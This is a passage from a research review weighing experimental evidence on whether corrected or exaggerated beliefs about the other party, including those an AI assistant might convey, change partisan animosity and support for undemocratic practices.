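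The same corrections had no effect on affective polarization. Participants who learned that the other party supported violence far less than they had believed became less supportive of it themselves, but they didn't like the party's supporters any more than the control group did. Mernyk and colleagues also found that affective polarization was unrelated to support for violence. A correction can therefore have important and lasting benefits without reducing dislike. By the same reasoning, an assistant that exaggerated one party's support for violence might make the other party's supporters more accepting of violence without increasing their dislike.

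Some evidence comes from other countries, but it too is mostly about outcomes other than dislike. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* reports that Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel became more opposed to violence between the groups after learning that the other group overwhelmingly opposed it.

### Competence and trustworthiness

Alain Cohn and Qingyi Wang of the University of Michigan studied beliefs that seem more closely tied to dislike, since someone who thinks the other party's supporters are stupid and dishonest has an obvious reason to dislike them. *Can Knowing the Truth Bring Us Closer Together* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) describes their experiment. Cohn and Wang had Democrats and Republicans complete tasks that measured cognitive ability and trustworthiness. They found no meaningful difference between the parties, but participants believed their own side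 was about 20 percent better on both. After participants saw the real results, these belief gaps shrank by more than 60 percent.

The gap on the feeling thermometer hardly changed. Cohn and Wang also asked participants how much money they would want for a ten-minute anonymous chat about politics, personal finance or pop culture. Before the correction, participants wanted about $1 more to chat with someone from the other party than with someone from their own. Afterward, the difference was about 30 percent smaller.

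It's unclear why the price changed when the thermometer didn't. Perhaps people use the thermometer to declare loyalty but base their price more on how they expect the conversation to go. If so, an assistant that made the other party seem foolish or dishonest could lead people to avoid that party's supporters without changing their thermometer ratings, the usual measure of affective polarization. But 30 cents is a small amount, and we can't tell from the narrower gap whether participants became more willing to talk to the other side or less eager to talk to their own.

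### Corrections that meet an argument

In most correction experiments, nobody disputes the correction. Outside them, some Democrats will soon dispute a poll that makes Republicans look good, and vice versa. Druckman (2022) tested what happens when someone disputes a correction in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 2023. The 1,384 participants were all Democrats or Republicans, including people who only leaned toward a party.

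Participants first estimated how much the average out-party supporter approved of political violence and of undemocratic acts, such as ignoring court rulings by the other party's judges. One group then saw the real survey figures. A second saw them with a short warning that polls can be unreliable, as the 2020 election had shown. A third saw them with unflattering evidence about the other party. For example, Republicans read that most Democrats had supported the protests against police after the killing of George Floyd, and Democrats that most Republicans thought the January 6 rioters were protecting democracy. All participants then gave their own views on a scale from 0 to 100.

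| What participants saw | Own support for violence | Own support for undemocratic acts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and a warning about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and unflattering evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The correction alone worked about as well as in earlier studies, but one paragraph expressing doubt removed nearly all of its effect, and the unflattering evidence removed about two-thirds. Druckman concludes that corrections are unreliable wherever parties compete, because each side has a reason to make the other look bad.

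An assistant could easily be the source of the doubt. Someone who has just read a reassuring poll might ask about it and get an answer that is mostly about why polls go wrong, or one that repeats the stereotype. But an assistant's exaggerations also compete with news reports, friends and other answers. The unflattering evidence in Druckman's experiment returned people most of the way to their starting point but didn't push them past it. Everyone who read that evidence had also read the correction, though, so the experiment didn't test exaggeration by itself.

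Druckman didn't test whether the correction changed animosity, but he did record thermometer ratings. After he adjusted for participants' other characteristics, those who felt warmer toward the other party were slightly more supportive of violence. He calls this puzzling and notes that earlier research found the same. This is another reason not to treat changes in support for violence as changes in dislike.

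### Unstable beliefs and stable hostility

*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) presents the broadest challenge. It combines a panel survey, a meta-analysis of earlier research and new experiments.

The panel followed 9,810 American partisans from fall 2022 to fall 2023. According to the journal's summary, *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), people's estimates of the other party's support for violence or undemocratic practices often changed by 16 to 23 percentage points between surveys, but their hostility was relatively stable. Dias and colleagues argue that beliefs this weakly held are unlikely to be an important cause of hostility, and that, for many people, normal fluctuations in these beliefs would overwhelm the effect of a correction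 within a month.

But a belief can fluctuate and still be consistently wrong. Suppose someone estimates in four surveys that 35, 55, 40 and 50 percent of the other party support violence, when the true figure is 5 percent. The answers vary by 20 points, but all of them are far too high, and this could support a steady dislike. In *From Our Archives*, More in Common describes weekly surveys of 1,000 Americans in which both sides persistently overestimate the other's willingness to condone political violence. Some of the fluctuation probably comes from asking people for a precise percentage they have never thought about.

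Random changes in individual answers tend to average out, so they don't necessarily erase a difference between groups either. Mernyk and colleagues still found a difference after a month. The panel is therefore some evidence that exact percentages don't matter much, but weaker evidence that people's general impression of the other party doesn't matter much. If the percentages are so unstable, assistants could probably change them easily, but so could anything else people read.

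For the meta-analysis, Dias and colleagues collected 67 statistical tests from 12 studies in eight papers, and judged the evidence that corrections work to be weak. The studies average more than five tests each, so many of the results must come from the same participants, and the tests provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. An overall verdict can also hide differences between outcomes. Mernyk and colleagues, for example, found a strong effect on support for violence but none on affective polarization.

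In the new experiments, which had 2,846 participants, Dias and colleagues changed people's beliefs about the out-party's demographics, policy attitudes and support for undemocratic practices. These changes had no consistent effect on people's own partisan animosity or their support for violence or undemocratic practices. The demographics result is hard to reconcile with Ahler and Sood's 6.4-point drop in dislike, but it is consistent with the 1.5 points that reading the facts added to the effect of guessing.

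Defenders of corrections mostly emphasize benefits other than reducing dislike. Beyond Conflict's *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (2025), a guide for practitioners, argues that corrections can be worthwhile even if their effects are short-lived, and describes them as a promising early tool but not a cure-all. It cites reductions in support for political violence and antidemocratic norms. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How to reduce partisan animosity*, one of the researchers behind the 25-treatment megastudy calls correcting misperceptions the most effective strategy they found for improving democratic attitudes. Neither defense contradicts the finding that corrections do little to reduce dislike. The main dispute is over whether corrections change attitudes toward violence and democratic norms. Mernyk and colleagues and Druckman found sizable effects,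 at least when nobody disputed the correction, while Dias and colleagues found no consistent effects.

### Does exaggeration do the opposite?

In one experiment, Dias and colleagues tested the effect of adding false beliefs, as an exaggerating assistant would, rather than correcting them. They showed participants false statistics that made the out-party look even worse than the participants already thought. Participants accepted the statistics and changed their beliefs, but their animosity and their support for violence or undemocratic practices didn't increase.

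This is the most relevant result in the correction literature, and it bears on two of the four links between an assistant's answers and national polarization. It is evidence that people believe exaggerated claims about the other party, at least when the claims look like survey results, but it is also evidence against the idea that the new belief then increases dislike. Participants' beliefs did change, so disbelief can't explain the lack of an effect on animosity.

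The experiment is less informative about small effects. Suppose the 2,846 participants were spread evenly over three experiments with two groups each, and thermometer ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points. Each experiment would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 3.6 points, but would miss a 1-point effect nearly nine times in ten. Ratings taken before the treatment would improve these odds, though probably not enough to make a 1-point effect easy to detect. A lasting rise of that size would matter nationally.

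Participants also saw the false statistics as bare numbers in a single survey, whereas an assistant can repeatedly add motives, examples and a tone of contempt. The experiment suggests that false numbers are unlikely to have a large immediate effect, but it didn't test the effect of months of answers in which one party's voters always seem to act out of fear or spite.

Exaggeration might have less effect than a correction of the same size for several reasons, but the evidence doesn't support one of them, that beliefs are already too negative to get much worse. Druckman's participants put the other party's average support for violence at about 43 to 46 out of 100 and its support for undemocratic acts at about 49 to 58, so their estimates could have been much higher. More in Common found that Democrats and Republicans each thought about half of the other party would support physical attacks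 on opponents if its candidate claimed the election was stolen, when 96 or 97 percent of both parties rejected the idea. Some participants also accepted Dias and colleagues' false statistics, which shows that beliefs can get worse.

Feelings toward the other party have less room to worsen than beliefs about it. If the average rating of the out-party is already in the 20s, many people must be close to 0, and the thermometer can't record any further dislike from those at 0. Bad news may also make less difference after a certain point. A person who thinks that half of the other party supports violence probably already feels most of the dislike that this belief can produce, so raising the figure to 70 percent might add little.

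Another possibility is that information has to be surprising to change feelings. In Ahler and Sood's experiments, the most misinformed people, who also got the biggest surprise, seemed to change most. An assistant that repeats a familiar stereotype would surprise hardly anyone. How much this matters depends on the topic. The average American thinks that 32 percent of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual, which is about 25 points too high. An exaggeration as surprising as the truth would put the figure at 57 percent, and it is hard to imagine an assistant claiming that.

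Policy opinions are different, because people exaggerate them less. Suppose the parties differ by 30 points on an issue. With the party gap ratio of about 1.35 that Jeoung and colleagues' data imply for people, a typical user would believe the difference is about 40 points. A model with GPT-6.1-Sol's ratio of 2.23 would put it at 67. The model's answer would be 27 points from the user's belief and the truth only 10, so the exaggeration would surprise the user more than the truth would. The 2.23 ratio comes from persona prompts and may well be too high for direct descriptions, but the example shows that users won't always be protected by finding a model's exaggeration unsurprising.

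A third reason for doubt is that dislike may cause the beliefs, so changing a belief would not change the dislike. Observational data partly fit this explanation. In a 2015 California poll, Ahler and Sood found that partisans with the most exaggerated beliefs about the other party scored 14 points higher on social distance than those with the least exaggerated. The difference fell to 8 points after they adjusted for how strongly people identified with a party and how they felt about groups such as evangelicals or union members. But feelings about these groups barely predicted people's guesses about how many of their members each party contained.

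Exaggerated beliefs about the other party and animosity toward it could also cause each other. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of the causes of animosity and attempts to reduce it, describes a vicious circle in which each party's exaggerated view of the other's wickedness goes along with more animosity of its own. If so, the effect of a small outside influence could grow over time, and a single survey experiment would measure only the initial effect.

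Research on political arguments cited by Druckman also gives a reason to expect exaggeration to have a larger effect than a correction. In that research, messages that fit what people already think had more influence than messages that didn't. Partisans already think poorly of the other party, so an unflattering description of it fits their beliefs better than a correction does.

On balance, the experiments don't justify reversing Ahler and Sood's 6.4-point effect to estimate the harm an assistant could do. In the experiments by Mernyk and colleagues, Cohn and Wang, and Dias and colleagues, beliefs changed substantially but dislike changed little or not at all. An immediate effect of between zero and 1 or 2 points from a single factual claim fits the evidence better.

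### Variety within the parties, and beliefs about one's own side

Most corrections deal with averages or percentages, but models also portray each party's supporters as too similar, and this error may matter more. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl studied 9,405 people and found that Americans vastly underestimate the variety of opinion within each party, according to a summary in National Affairs' *All sides*. Unlike most earlier researchers, they found little evidence that people overestimate how extreme the average Democrat or Republican is. Beliefs about variety and about the average both predicted animosity.

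If Lelkes and the others are right, an assistant that gets the average correct but describes all Republicans as holding the same view would reinforce the mistake people actually make. But there is little evidence that this mistake causes animosity. In an earlier abstract, based on 6,158 participants, they reported that correcting beliefs about variety reduced animosity. In the abstract of the published paper, they report only that these beliefs and animosity are related.

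An assistant could also change how people feel about the other party by misdescribing their own party. *Explanations of and interventions against affective polarization* (You and Lee, 2024) argues that people copy what they believe is their own party's attitude toward the other side. A belief about what most members of one's own party think or do is called an in-party norm. A Democrat who believes that most Democrats despise Republicans may come to despise them too in order to fit in.

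In a study by You and Lee, 123 Democrats and 114 Republicans rated the other party on a feeling thermometer and guessed how the average member of each party would rate the opposing side. Guesses about their own party explained 13.2 percent of the variance in participants' ratings, while guesses about the other party explained 1.6 percent. The researchers then reanalyzed data from 702 participants in a study by Mernyk and colleagues. Beliefs about their own party's support for violence explained 52 percent of the variance in participants' own support, while beliefs about the other party's support explained none.

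These figures may exaggerate the power of norms. People often assume that others on their side feel as they do, so a Democrat who hates Republicans will guess that other Democrats hate them too. That would produce the same correlation even if people weren't copying each other. The comparison is also narrow, because You and Lee compared in-party norms only with beliefs about the other party's hostility, not with beliefs about its policies or membership. Audits of language models have mainly measured errors about policies and membership.

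In a pilot experiment with 216 Democrats and 216 Republicans, You and Lee told some participants how their own party's supporters really felt about the other side, some how the other side felt about them, some both and some neither. Among Republicans, learning how their own party's supporters felt improved feelings toward Democrats, relative to feelings toward Republicans, by 20.5 points. Among Democrats, it had no significant effect, and the estimate was 10 points in the opposite direction. Learning how the other side felt had no significant effect on either party.

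An effect of 20 points would be remarkable, but the estimate comes from a small sample and has a standard error of about 8. Averaging the two parties' results gives an improvement of about 5 points with a standard error of nearly 6, which could easily be chance. You and Lee suggest that the correction was weaker for Democrats. Democrats learned that their own party was 18 to 24 percent warmer toward the other side than they had guessed, while Republicans learned that theirs was 36 to 51 percent warmer. A weaker correction might explain a smaller effect among Democrats, but not an effect in the opposite direction.

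There is other evidence that people misjudge their own side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes data in which the political scientist Lea Pradella found that partisans feel more empathy toward the other party than they expect others on their own side to feel. An assistant could make this misjudgment worse even when answering a question about the user's own party. If a Democrat asks what Democrats think of Trump voters and the assistant answers that Democrats see those voters as a threat to the country, the user learns what Democrats supposedly believe and also how a Democrat is expected to feel. Audits that check only how models describe each party's policy views would miss this.

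## Megastudies and meta-analysis: how large the effects are and how long they last

The correction experiments are hard to compare because each team chose its own participants, questions and control group. If one correction lowers dislike by 6 points and another has no effect, those choices could be the reason. A megastudy removes such differences by testing all its treatments in one experiment. It also measures every treatment's effect on every outcome, so researchers can see which attitudes tend to change together.

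Voelkel and colleagues asked academics and activists for treatments that might reduce partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices or support for partisan violence. Robb Willer, one of the study's leaders, told the Niskanen Center that each treatment had to fit into an online survey and take less than eight minutes. The researchers received 252 submissions from 419 people in 17 countries. With the help of 29 experts, they chose 25 treatments, 18 of which had not appeared in earlier research. In spring 2022 they randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to one of the treatments or a control group. The participants came from opt-in internet panels, with quotas to match each party's supporters on key demographics.

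The measure of animosity averaged two scores from 0 to 100. One was a feeling thermometer, reversed so that colder ratings scored higher. For the other, participants divided 50 cents between themselves and a stranger from the other party, and the more they kept, the higher their score. The money is a useful check on the ratings, because participants who have just watched a film about the other side's decency can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and a warm rating costs them no money. People in the control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents. Treatments that improved the thermometer ratings most also tended to increase the gifts most (correlation 0.83).

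The control group's average animosity was 68.1, with a standard deviation of 20.5. Twenty-three of the 25 treatments lowered it, by up to 10.5 points, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points. Academics had expected fewer treatments to work. *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft with fuller tables, reports that they had given the average treatment a 47 percent chance of reducing animosity.

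Some of the 5-point effect probably has nothing to do with the treatments' content. The main control group went straight to the questions. A second control group first read about the three branches of government, and its animosity was 1.8 points lower. Perhaps any calm civic task has a small effect. People who dislike such tasks may also have quit, leaving a group that was less hostile to the other party. About 98 percent of the main control group finished the survey, compared with 87 percent of the civics group and 78 percent of those assigned to the most effective treatment. The researchers later got nearly half of those who quit to answer the questions. Including them reduced the largest effect from 10.5 to 9.0 points and the civics text's effect from 1.8 to about 1.2.

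### Corrections and their competitors

Five of the treatments corrected misperceptions. In the "division" treatment, participants watched a film in which Democrats and Republicans learned that the other side was less extreme on immigration, and dehumanized them less, than they had expected. In the "democracy" treatment, participants guessed how many supporters of the other party would back each of eight undemocratic actions, such as rejecting an election they had lost, and saw the survey result after each guess. The "opportunism" treatment corrected beliefs about whether the other side would accept disasters, such as mass deaths from COVID-19, to improve its chances in the next election. The "opposition" treatment corrected beliefs about how strongly the other side objected to things the participant's own party might do, such as redrawing voting districts in its favor. A chatbot delivered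 the fifth correction, which was about policy.

The table compares the corrections with the four strongest treatments. Negative numbers are improvements, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Treatment | Partisan animosity | Thermometer alone | Support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of political opponents bonding | −10.5 | −8.9 | −1.0 |
| Shared "exhausted majority" identity | −10.2 | −11.2 | +1.5 |
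| Shared national identity | −9.2 | −12.0 | −1.6 |
| Sympathetic personal stories | −9.0 | −9.2 | −1.3 |
| Correction: division | −8.2 | −10.3 | −2.2 |
| Correction: democracy | −6.1 | −7.5 | −5.8 |
| Correction: opportunism | −6.0 | −6.1 | +1.6 |
| Correction: policy, by chatbot | −3.3 | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| Correction: opposition | −3.0 | −4.3 | +0.3 |

On average, the corrections lowered animosity by 5.3 points, about the same as the average treatment. The four strongest treatments averaged 9.7 points. Two of them showed likable people with different politics. The best used a Heineken commercial in which pairs of British strangers assemble a bar, learn that they disagree about issues such as feminism or climate change, and stay for a beer anyway. The other two emphasized something Democrats and Republicans have in common, either being American or being tired of political conflict.

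Some of the other treatments also corrected misperceptions, though. The "exhausted majority" text said that news media profit from division and that heavy news consumers have the most exaggerated picture of the other side. The national identity text said that most members of both parties reject violence and like each other. The megastudy can't show how much of these texts' effect came from the corrections, because it compares whole treatments, which also differ in length, medium and polish.

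The chatbot was almost certainly scripted, and it ran months before ChatGPT was released. Participants guessed where the average Democrat and Republican stood on gun control, immigration and climate change, and after each guess the chatbot gave them the correct answer from a credible source. It then told them about issues on which more than 70 percent of Americans agree. The result is evidence about the effect of accurate information about people's policy views, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a conversation with a modern assistant.

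Of the results in the table, the weak one for policy matters most to the question of caricature, because audits of language models have mostly measured policy opinions. Another treatment showed participants how much the parties' supporters overlapped on eight policies, and it lowered animosity by only 3.4 points. The effects of both policy treatments shrink to about 1.5 points when participants are compared with people who read the civics text. If exaggeration raised animosity by as much as correction lowers it, several minutes of exaggerated claims about what the other party wants might raise it by 1 or 2 points, or by about 3 using the larger estimates.

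Beliefs about the other side's contempt or dishonesty seem to matter more. The democracy correction lowered animosity by 6.1 points, or about 4.3 compared with the civics text. This is hard to reconcile with Dias and colleagues' finding that corrections have no consistent effect on animosity, and it is more than the 1 or 2 points that seemed plausible for a single factual claim. But participants got eight corrections in a row, all on a threatening subject. An assistant that exaggerated how many of the other party's voters would overturn an election could therefore do more damage than one that exaggerated their views on taxes, although the evidence that models exaggerate support for overturning elections is much weaker.

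### Why support for undemocratic practices is a separate problem

The democracy correction reduced support for undemocratic practices the most, by 5.8 points, and only six of the 25 treatments reduced it at all. The four treatments that had lowered animosity the most each changed support for these practices by less than 2 points.

The democracy correction probably did well because its content closely matched the outcome. People who expect the other side to cheat have a reason to cheat first, and that reason weakens when they learn that few of the other side's supporters would approve. Emphasizing a shared national identity doesn't address that reason. Voelkel and colleagues say we should expect corrections to change only attitudes related to their subject, and the results for the other corrections support this. The policy correction had no detectable effect on support for undemocratic practices,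 and the opportunism correction slightly increased it.

Corrections can reduce partisan animosity as well as support for undemocratic practices. The democracy correction lowered both by about 6 points. It stood out on undemocratic practices because the other interventions were so ineffective there.

Voelkel and colleagues checked whether the treatments that most reduced partisan animosity also most reduced support for undemocratic practices, as would be expected if animosity caused that support. Across the 25 treatments, the correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.25, about half of what academics and practitioners had predicted. The correlation between effects on animosity and effects on support for violence was −0.02. With only 25 treatments, the true value behind the 0.25 estimate could easily be zero, but it could also be above 0.5, so the study doesn't exclude a moderate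 link.

The treatments that backfired are more persuasive evidence. Three reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices. Another, a video about the collapse of democracy in other countries, lowered animosity by 4.8 points and support for undemocratic practices by 4.7, but raised support for violence by 2.3, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. The video ended with footage of the January 6 attack on the Capitol, which many Republicans consider a legitimate protest.

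Animosity was more closely linked to some other outcomes. Treatments that reduced it also tended to make people more comfortable having friends in the other party (a correlation of 0.71) and less willing to vote for candidates of their own party who had broken democratic rules (0.56). Voelkel and colleagues suggest that voting is different because refusing to support one's own candidate helps the other party, and people who hate that party are reluctant to help it.

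An earlier study by Voelkel and others also lowered animosity without improving antidemocratic attitudes, according to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab. One objection to all such experiments is that they measure both outcomes within minutes, while any effect of warmer feelings on people's principles might take weeks. *Third Time's the Charm*, a conference paper from April 2026, tests this possibility with three treatments that each last several weeks.

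The United States may also be a special case. Berntzen, a researcher on a 2026 experiment in nine democracies, told the University of Bergen that American polarization may be too high for an experiment to reduce, and that it is misleading to treat the country as a model for others. But the megastudy did reduce animosity among Americans, at least briefly.

### What is left after two weeks

About two weeks after the experiment, Voelkel and colleagues resurveyed people from the control groups and from ten of the treatments, including the seven with the largest initial effects on animosity. About half of those invited responded, 8,644 people in total. Six of the ten treatments still had a detectable effect on animosity, and on average 32 percent of the initial effect remained.

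| Treatment | Immediate drop in animosity | Drop after two weeks | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of political opponents bonding | 10.5 | 4.1 | 39 |
| Shared "exhausted majority" identity | 10.2 | 4.5 | 44 |
| Shared national identity | 9.2 | 4.0 | 43 |
| Sympathetic personal stories | 9.0 | 2.7 | 30 |
| Correction: division | 8.2 | 2.9 | 35 |
| Benefits of empathy | 7.0 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Correction: democracy | 6.1 | 3.4 | 56 |

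The democracy correction had the highest retention, but the figure is imprecise. Its effect after two weeks could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 6 points, a retention of about 17 to 95 percent. When the researchers included everyone who took the second survey, even people who had quit the first, the effect was 2.8 points for the democracy correction and 1.8 for the division correction. The follow-up didn't include the chatbot or the other two corrections, so nobody knows how long the policy quiz's effect lasted.

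Effects on support for undemocratic practices faded much faster, with only 7 percent of the effect remaining on average. The democracy correction at first lowered this support by 5.8 points, but two weeks later the reduction was only 0.6 points. It kept about half of its effect on dislike, even though its designers had mainly targeted support for undemocratic practices. This difference is odd and may be partly chance, since both two-week estimates have a margin of error of more than 2 points. People may also have forgotten the figures but kept a slightly better impression of the other side. If so, an assistant's exaggerations could also leave an impression after the user has forgotten the details.

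*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. On average, a treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. This is reassuringly close to the megastudy's average of 5.0, but the 25 studies probably include the megastudy, in which case the two averages share some data.

They estimate that less of the effect lasts. According to *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, published by Westwood's university, Dartmouth, 75 percent of the reduction disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two. A typical effect of 5.4 points would therefore shrink to about 1.4 points after a week. The megastudy's retention figure of 32 percent after two weeks is higher partly because Voelkel and colleagues mostly retested their strongest treatments, and they note that larger effects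 were more likely to last. The lower estimate is probably the better guide for an ordinary message.

### Stacking and repeating treatments

An assistant's influence would come from many small exposures. Holliday and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on whether such exposures add up, although their treatments were meant to reduce animosity. In the first, with about 3,500 people, some participants received several treatments in one sitting. In the second, with more than 5,000, some received a treatment again later, as a "booster shot". Neither approach reduced animosity substantially more, or for substantially longer, than a single treatment did.

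The stacking result is the more informative of the two. If effects added up, two average treatments would lower animosity by nearly 11 points instead of 5.4. An experiment with 3,500 people would be very likely to detect a difference that large, even if split into four groups. Its absence suggests that the first treatment achieves most of the reduction that a second one could. The megastudy fits this pattern. Its national identity treatment deliberately combined several techniques, as Willer told the Niskanen Center, but did no better overall than the best of the simpler treatments. By the same logic, ten caricatures in one conversation are probably much less than ten times as harmful as one.

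The booster experiment is harder to interpret because the effects fade quickly. Suppose people receive the same treatment twice, a week apart, and each dose has its full effect of 5.4 points. Only 1.4 points of the first effect remain by the time of the second dose, so even if the effects add up perfectly, the total is 6.8 points, just 1.4 more than a single recent treatment would produce. With 5,000 people in four groups and a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would fail to detect a difference of that size more often than not. Ratings taken beforehand would improve the odds of detecting it, though dropouts between surveys would worsen them.

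The lack of a booster effect is therefore consistent with two explanations. Repetition may add nothing because people have already absorbed the message, in which case a hundred exaggerated answers from an assistant would do little more harm than one. Or each exposure may have its full effect, which then fades before the next exposure. In that case, the harm would depend on how often people ask, and someone who discusses politics with an assistant every day has much less time to recover between answers than a participant in a survey with long gaps. The booster experiment does make it unlikely that repetition makes each new exposure more powerful than the last.

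A person who sees the same video twice learns nothing new the second time, but an assistant might exaggerate Republicans' views on guns one day and on schools another, and each answer would be new to the user. The stacking experiment comes closer to testing such varied messages because it combined different treatments, but it delivered them all in one sitting.

### What short-lived effects can show

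The same 5-point effect can seem large or small, depending on the comparison. Voelkel and colleagues note that their average effect equals about eight years of the rise in animosity between 1978 and 2016. According to Dartmouth, the average effect in the meta-analysis is smaller than the 7-point rise between the 2016 and 2020 elections alone. Both comparisons are correct, but they set a temporary change beside a lasting one. A treatment that offsets eight years of the rise but loses most of its effect within a week doesn't change the long-term trend.

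The two teams agree on more than these comparisons suggest. Voelkel and colleagues wanted to find general strategies that change people's feelings, so that others could build them into things people see repeatedly, such as social media feeds, political journalism and politicians' speeches. They never claimed that a short online treatment would have large and lasting effects. Holliday and colleagues likewise consider the treatments useful for studying the psychology of polarization, but not enough to reduce conflict across a society. They would focus on political leaders' behavior and the incentives that reward them for stirring up conflict.

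Keskintürk (2025) argues in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* that brief treatments change which considerations are on people's minds when they answer a survey, but not their underlying dispositions. Research on political attitudes over the life course finds that most people fluctuate around a stable personal baseline, which they form early. On this view, a 5-point drop in animosity immediately after a heartwarming video does little to explain why Americans dislike each other.

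This argument explains the rapid fading well, but it explains the effects that remained in the megastudy less well. People are unlikely to still be thinking about a video they watched two weeks earlier, yet several treatments had effects of 3 or 4 points at that point. The baseline also can't be completely fixed. An increase of 7 points in four years is too fast to be explained by younger voters replacing older ones who die, although part of it may be due to another change in survey method.

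Showing that a treatment reduces partisan animosity doesn't show what caused the animosity. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that, if seeing sympathetic opponents reduces animosity, a media environment that rarely shows them probably contributes to it. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the experiment. A lack of aspirin doesn't cause headaches, even though aspirin relieves them. Similarly, accurate information about the other party reduces dislike for a week, but this doesn't prove that inaccurate information produced the dislike.

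Willer told the Niskanen Center that the most effective way to make the effects last would be to change people's information environments so that they constantly get what the best treatments provided once, including accurate information about the other party's supporters. He thinks the information people get now is, on balance, inaccurate. An assistant is part of that environment for people who use it every day, and it could make their information about the other party more accurate or less.

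*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the closest study to a megastudy from that year, tested a lasting change in what people see. The researchers recruited 9,386 people to install a browser extension that could change which posts they saw on three social media platforms. They randomly assigned participants to one of five alternative ranking algorithms or to a control group for six months around the 2024 presidential election. On average, the alternative algorithms reduced affective polarization. This is evidence that a lasting change in what people see can matter outside a survey, even if the effects of single messages fade. It doesn't show that the effects of repeated exposure accumulated, because an effect that faded in days would also persist for as long as the feed kept renewing it. Similarly, an assistant's short-lived effect would persist for as long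 as people's use of the assistant kept renewing it.

How reassuring this fading is about assistants depends on its cause. If people return to a personal baseline, as Keskintürk believes, the effect of an exaggerated answer should fade about as quickly as that of a correction. But Westwood, in the Dartmouth account, describes attempts to reduce polarization as working against "a powerful, unending tide" of politicians and media that profit from outrage. If corrections fade because those politicians and media counteract them, the effect of an exaggerated answer could last longer, since much of what the user sees afterward would agree with it. Experiments designed only to make people like each other more can't separate these explanations. Separating them would take experiments that make the other party look worse and then measure how long the damage lasts.

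## Experiments with media that make the other party look worse

News stories and social media posts caricatured partisans long before chatbots existed, and researchers have tested how seeing these caricatures affects people. Unlike experiments with corrections, most of these experiments push participants' beliefs or feelings in the harmful direction.

### Generic sentences

"Democrats want to defund the police" is what linguists call a generic, a sentence that attributes something to a group without specifying what share of its members it applies to. People readily accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few mosquitoes do, because the trait sets mosquitoes apart from other insects. But someone who knew nothing about mosquitoes could easily conclude that most of them carry it. A speaker can therefore use a generic on little evidence and may lead listeners to infer much more than that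 evidence supports.

*Generically partisan* (Novoa, Echelbarger and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies of political generics with 1,767 participants. People endorsed a generic about a party if they thought it was true of that party more often than of the other, even when they believed that well under half of its supporters fit the description. They also tended to remember politicians' statements as generics, whether or not the politicians had used them. When statements gave people new political information, generics led them to see a larger difference between the parties than more qualified statements did.

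Suppose that 30 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans want to cut police budgets, a difference of 25 points. A speaker can defend the generic statement "Democrats want to cut police budgets" because the view is six times as common among Democrats as among Republicans. A listener who takes it to mean 80 percent of Democrats, and guesses correctly about Republicans, sees a difference of 75 points. That is a party gap ratio of 3, although nobody has stated a false figure. The speaker's comparison is close to the ratio Ahler and Sood use to explain stereotypes, so the generic statement in effect passes on a stereotype without the percentages that would show how many Democrats hold the view.

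An assistant that summarizes public opinion is likely to use generics, because summaries have to be short and percentages are easy to cut. Many questions are also phrased as generics, and a natural answer keeps the question's wording. Adding "many" or "some" may not help much if readers forget the qualifier, as Novoa and colleagues' participants tended to. Giving a figure for each party might work better, since a reader who remembers that 30 percent of Democrats hold a view can't easily conclude that all of them do.

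These studies measured how far apart people think the parties are, so they are evidence about belief and not about dislike.

### Charts that magnify a difference

An accurate chart can also exaggerate. In *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions*, Tartaglione and de-Wit (2024) showed people real survey data on whether immigration is good for the economy. The 3,300 American participants compared Democrats with Republicans, and the 3,303 British participants compared people who voted to leave the European Union with those who voted to remain.

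One group saw a bar chart with the full answer scale. Another saw the same averages on a chart whose vertical axis covered only 1.5 standard deviations, which made the difference look much larger. A third saw icons that showed how much the two sides' answers overlapped, and a fourth saw no data and relied on what they already knew. These are the American results:

| Outcome | No data | Magnified chart | Full-scale chart | Icons |
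|---|---|---|---|---|
| How polarizing the issue seems (0–100) | 59.7 | 58.0 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
| Estimated share of the two parties with the same opinion (%) | 42.6 | 43.5 | 54.3 | 54.5 |
| Change in affective polarization | −5.7 | −1.8 | −4.9 | −4.1 |

Compared with the full-scale chart, the magnified chart made the issue seem 5.4 points more polarizing and lowered people's estimates of the overlap by about 11 percentage points. But people who saw the magnified chart answered almost exactly like people who saw no data. The magnified chart seems to have left an existing misperception in place, whereas the other charts reduced it. The British results followed the same pattern. An assistant that exaggerates about as much as its users do might likewise leave them no worse informed but deprive them of a correction.

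The charts had no statistically significant effect on affective polarization in either country. There was a hint of harm in the United States, where affective polarization fell least among people who saw the magnified chart, and differences that large would arise by chance only about 7 percent of the time. But in Britain, it fell more after the magnified chart (8.8) than after the full-scale one (6.3). Together, the two results look like noise. Participants also had very little exposure, seeing just one chart about one issue.

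### News about a divided public

*Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?* (Levendusky and Malhotra, 2016) analyzed a sample of 328 American newspaper articles from election years between 2000 and 2012 that used the word "polarization" or a variant of it. About a quarter of the articles on political polarization contained rude or disparaging remarks about the other party. In a smaller sample, nearly 70 percent of news stories illustrated the division with individual people's views.

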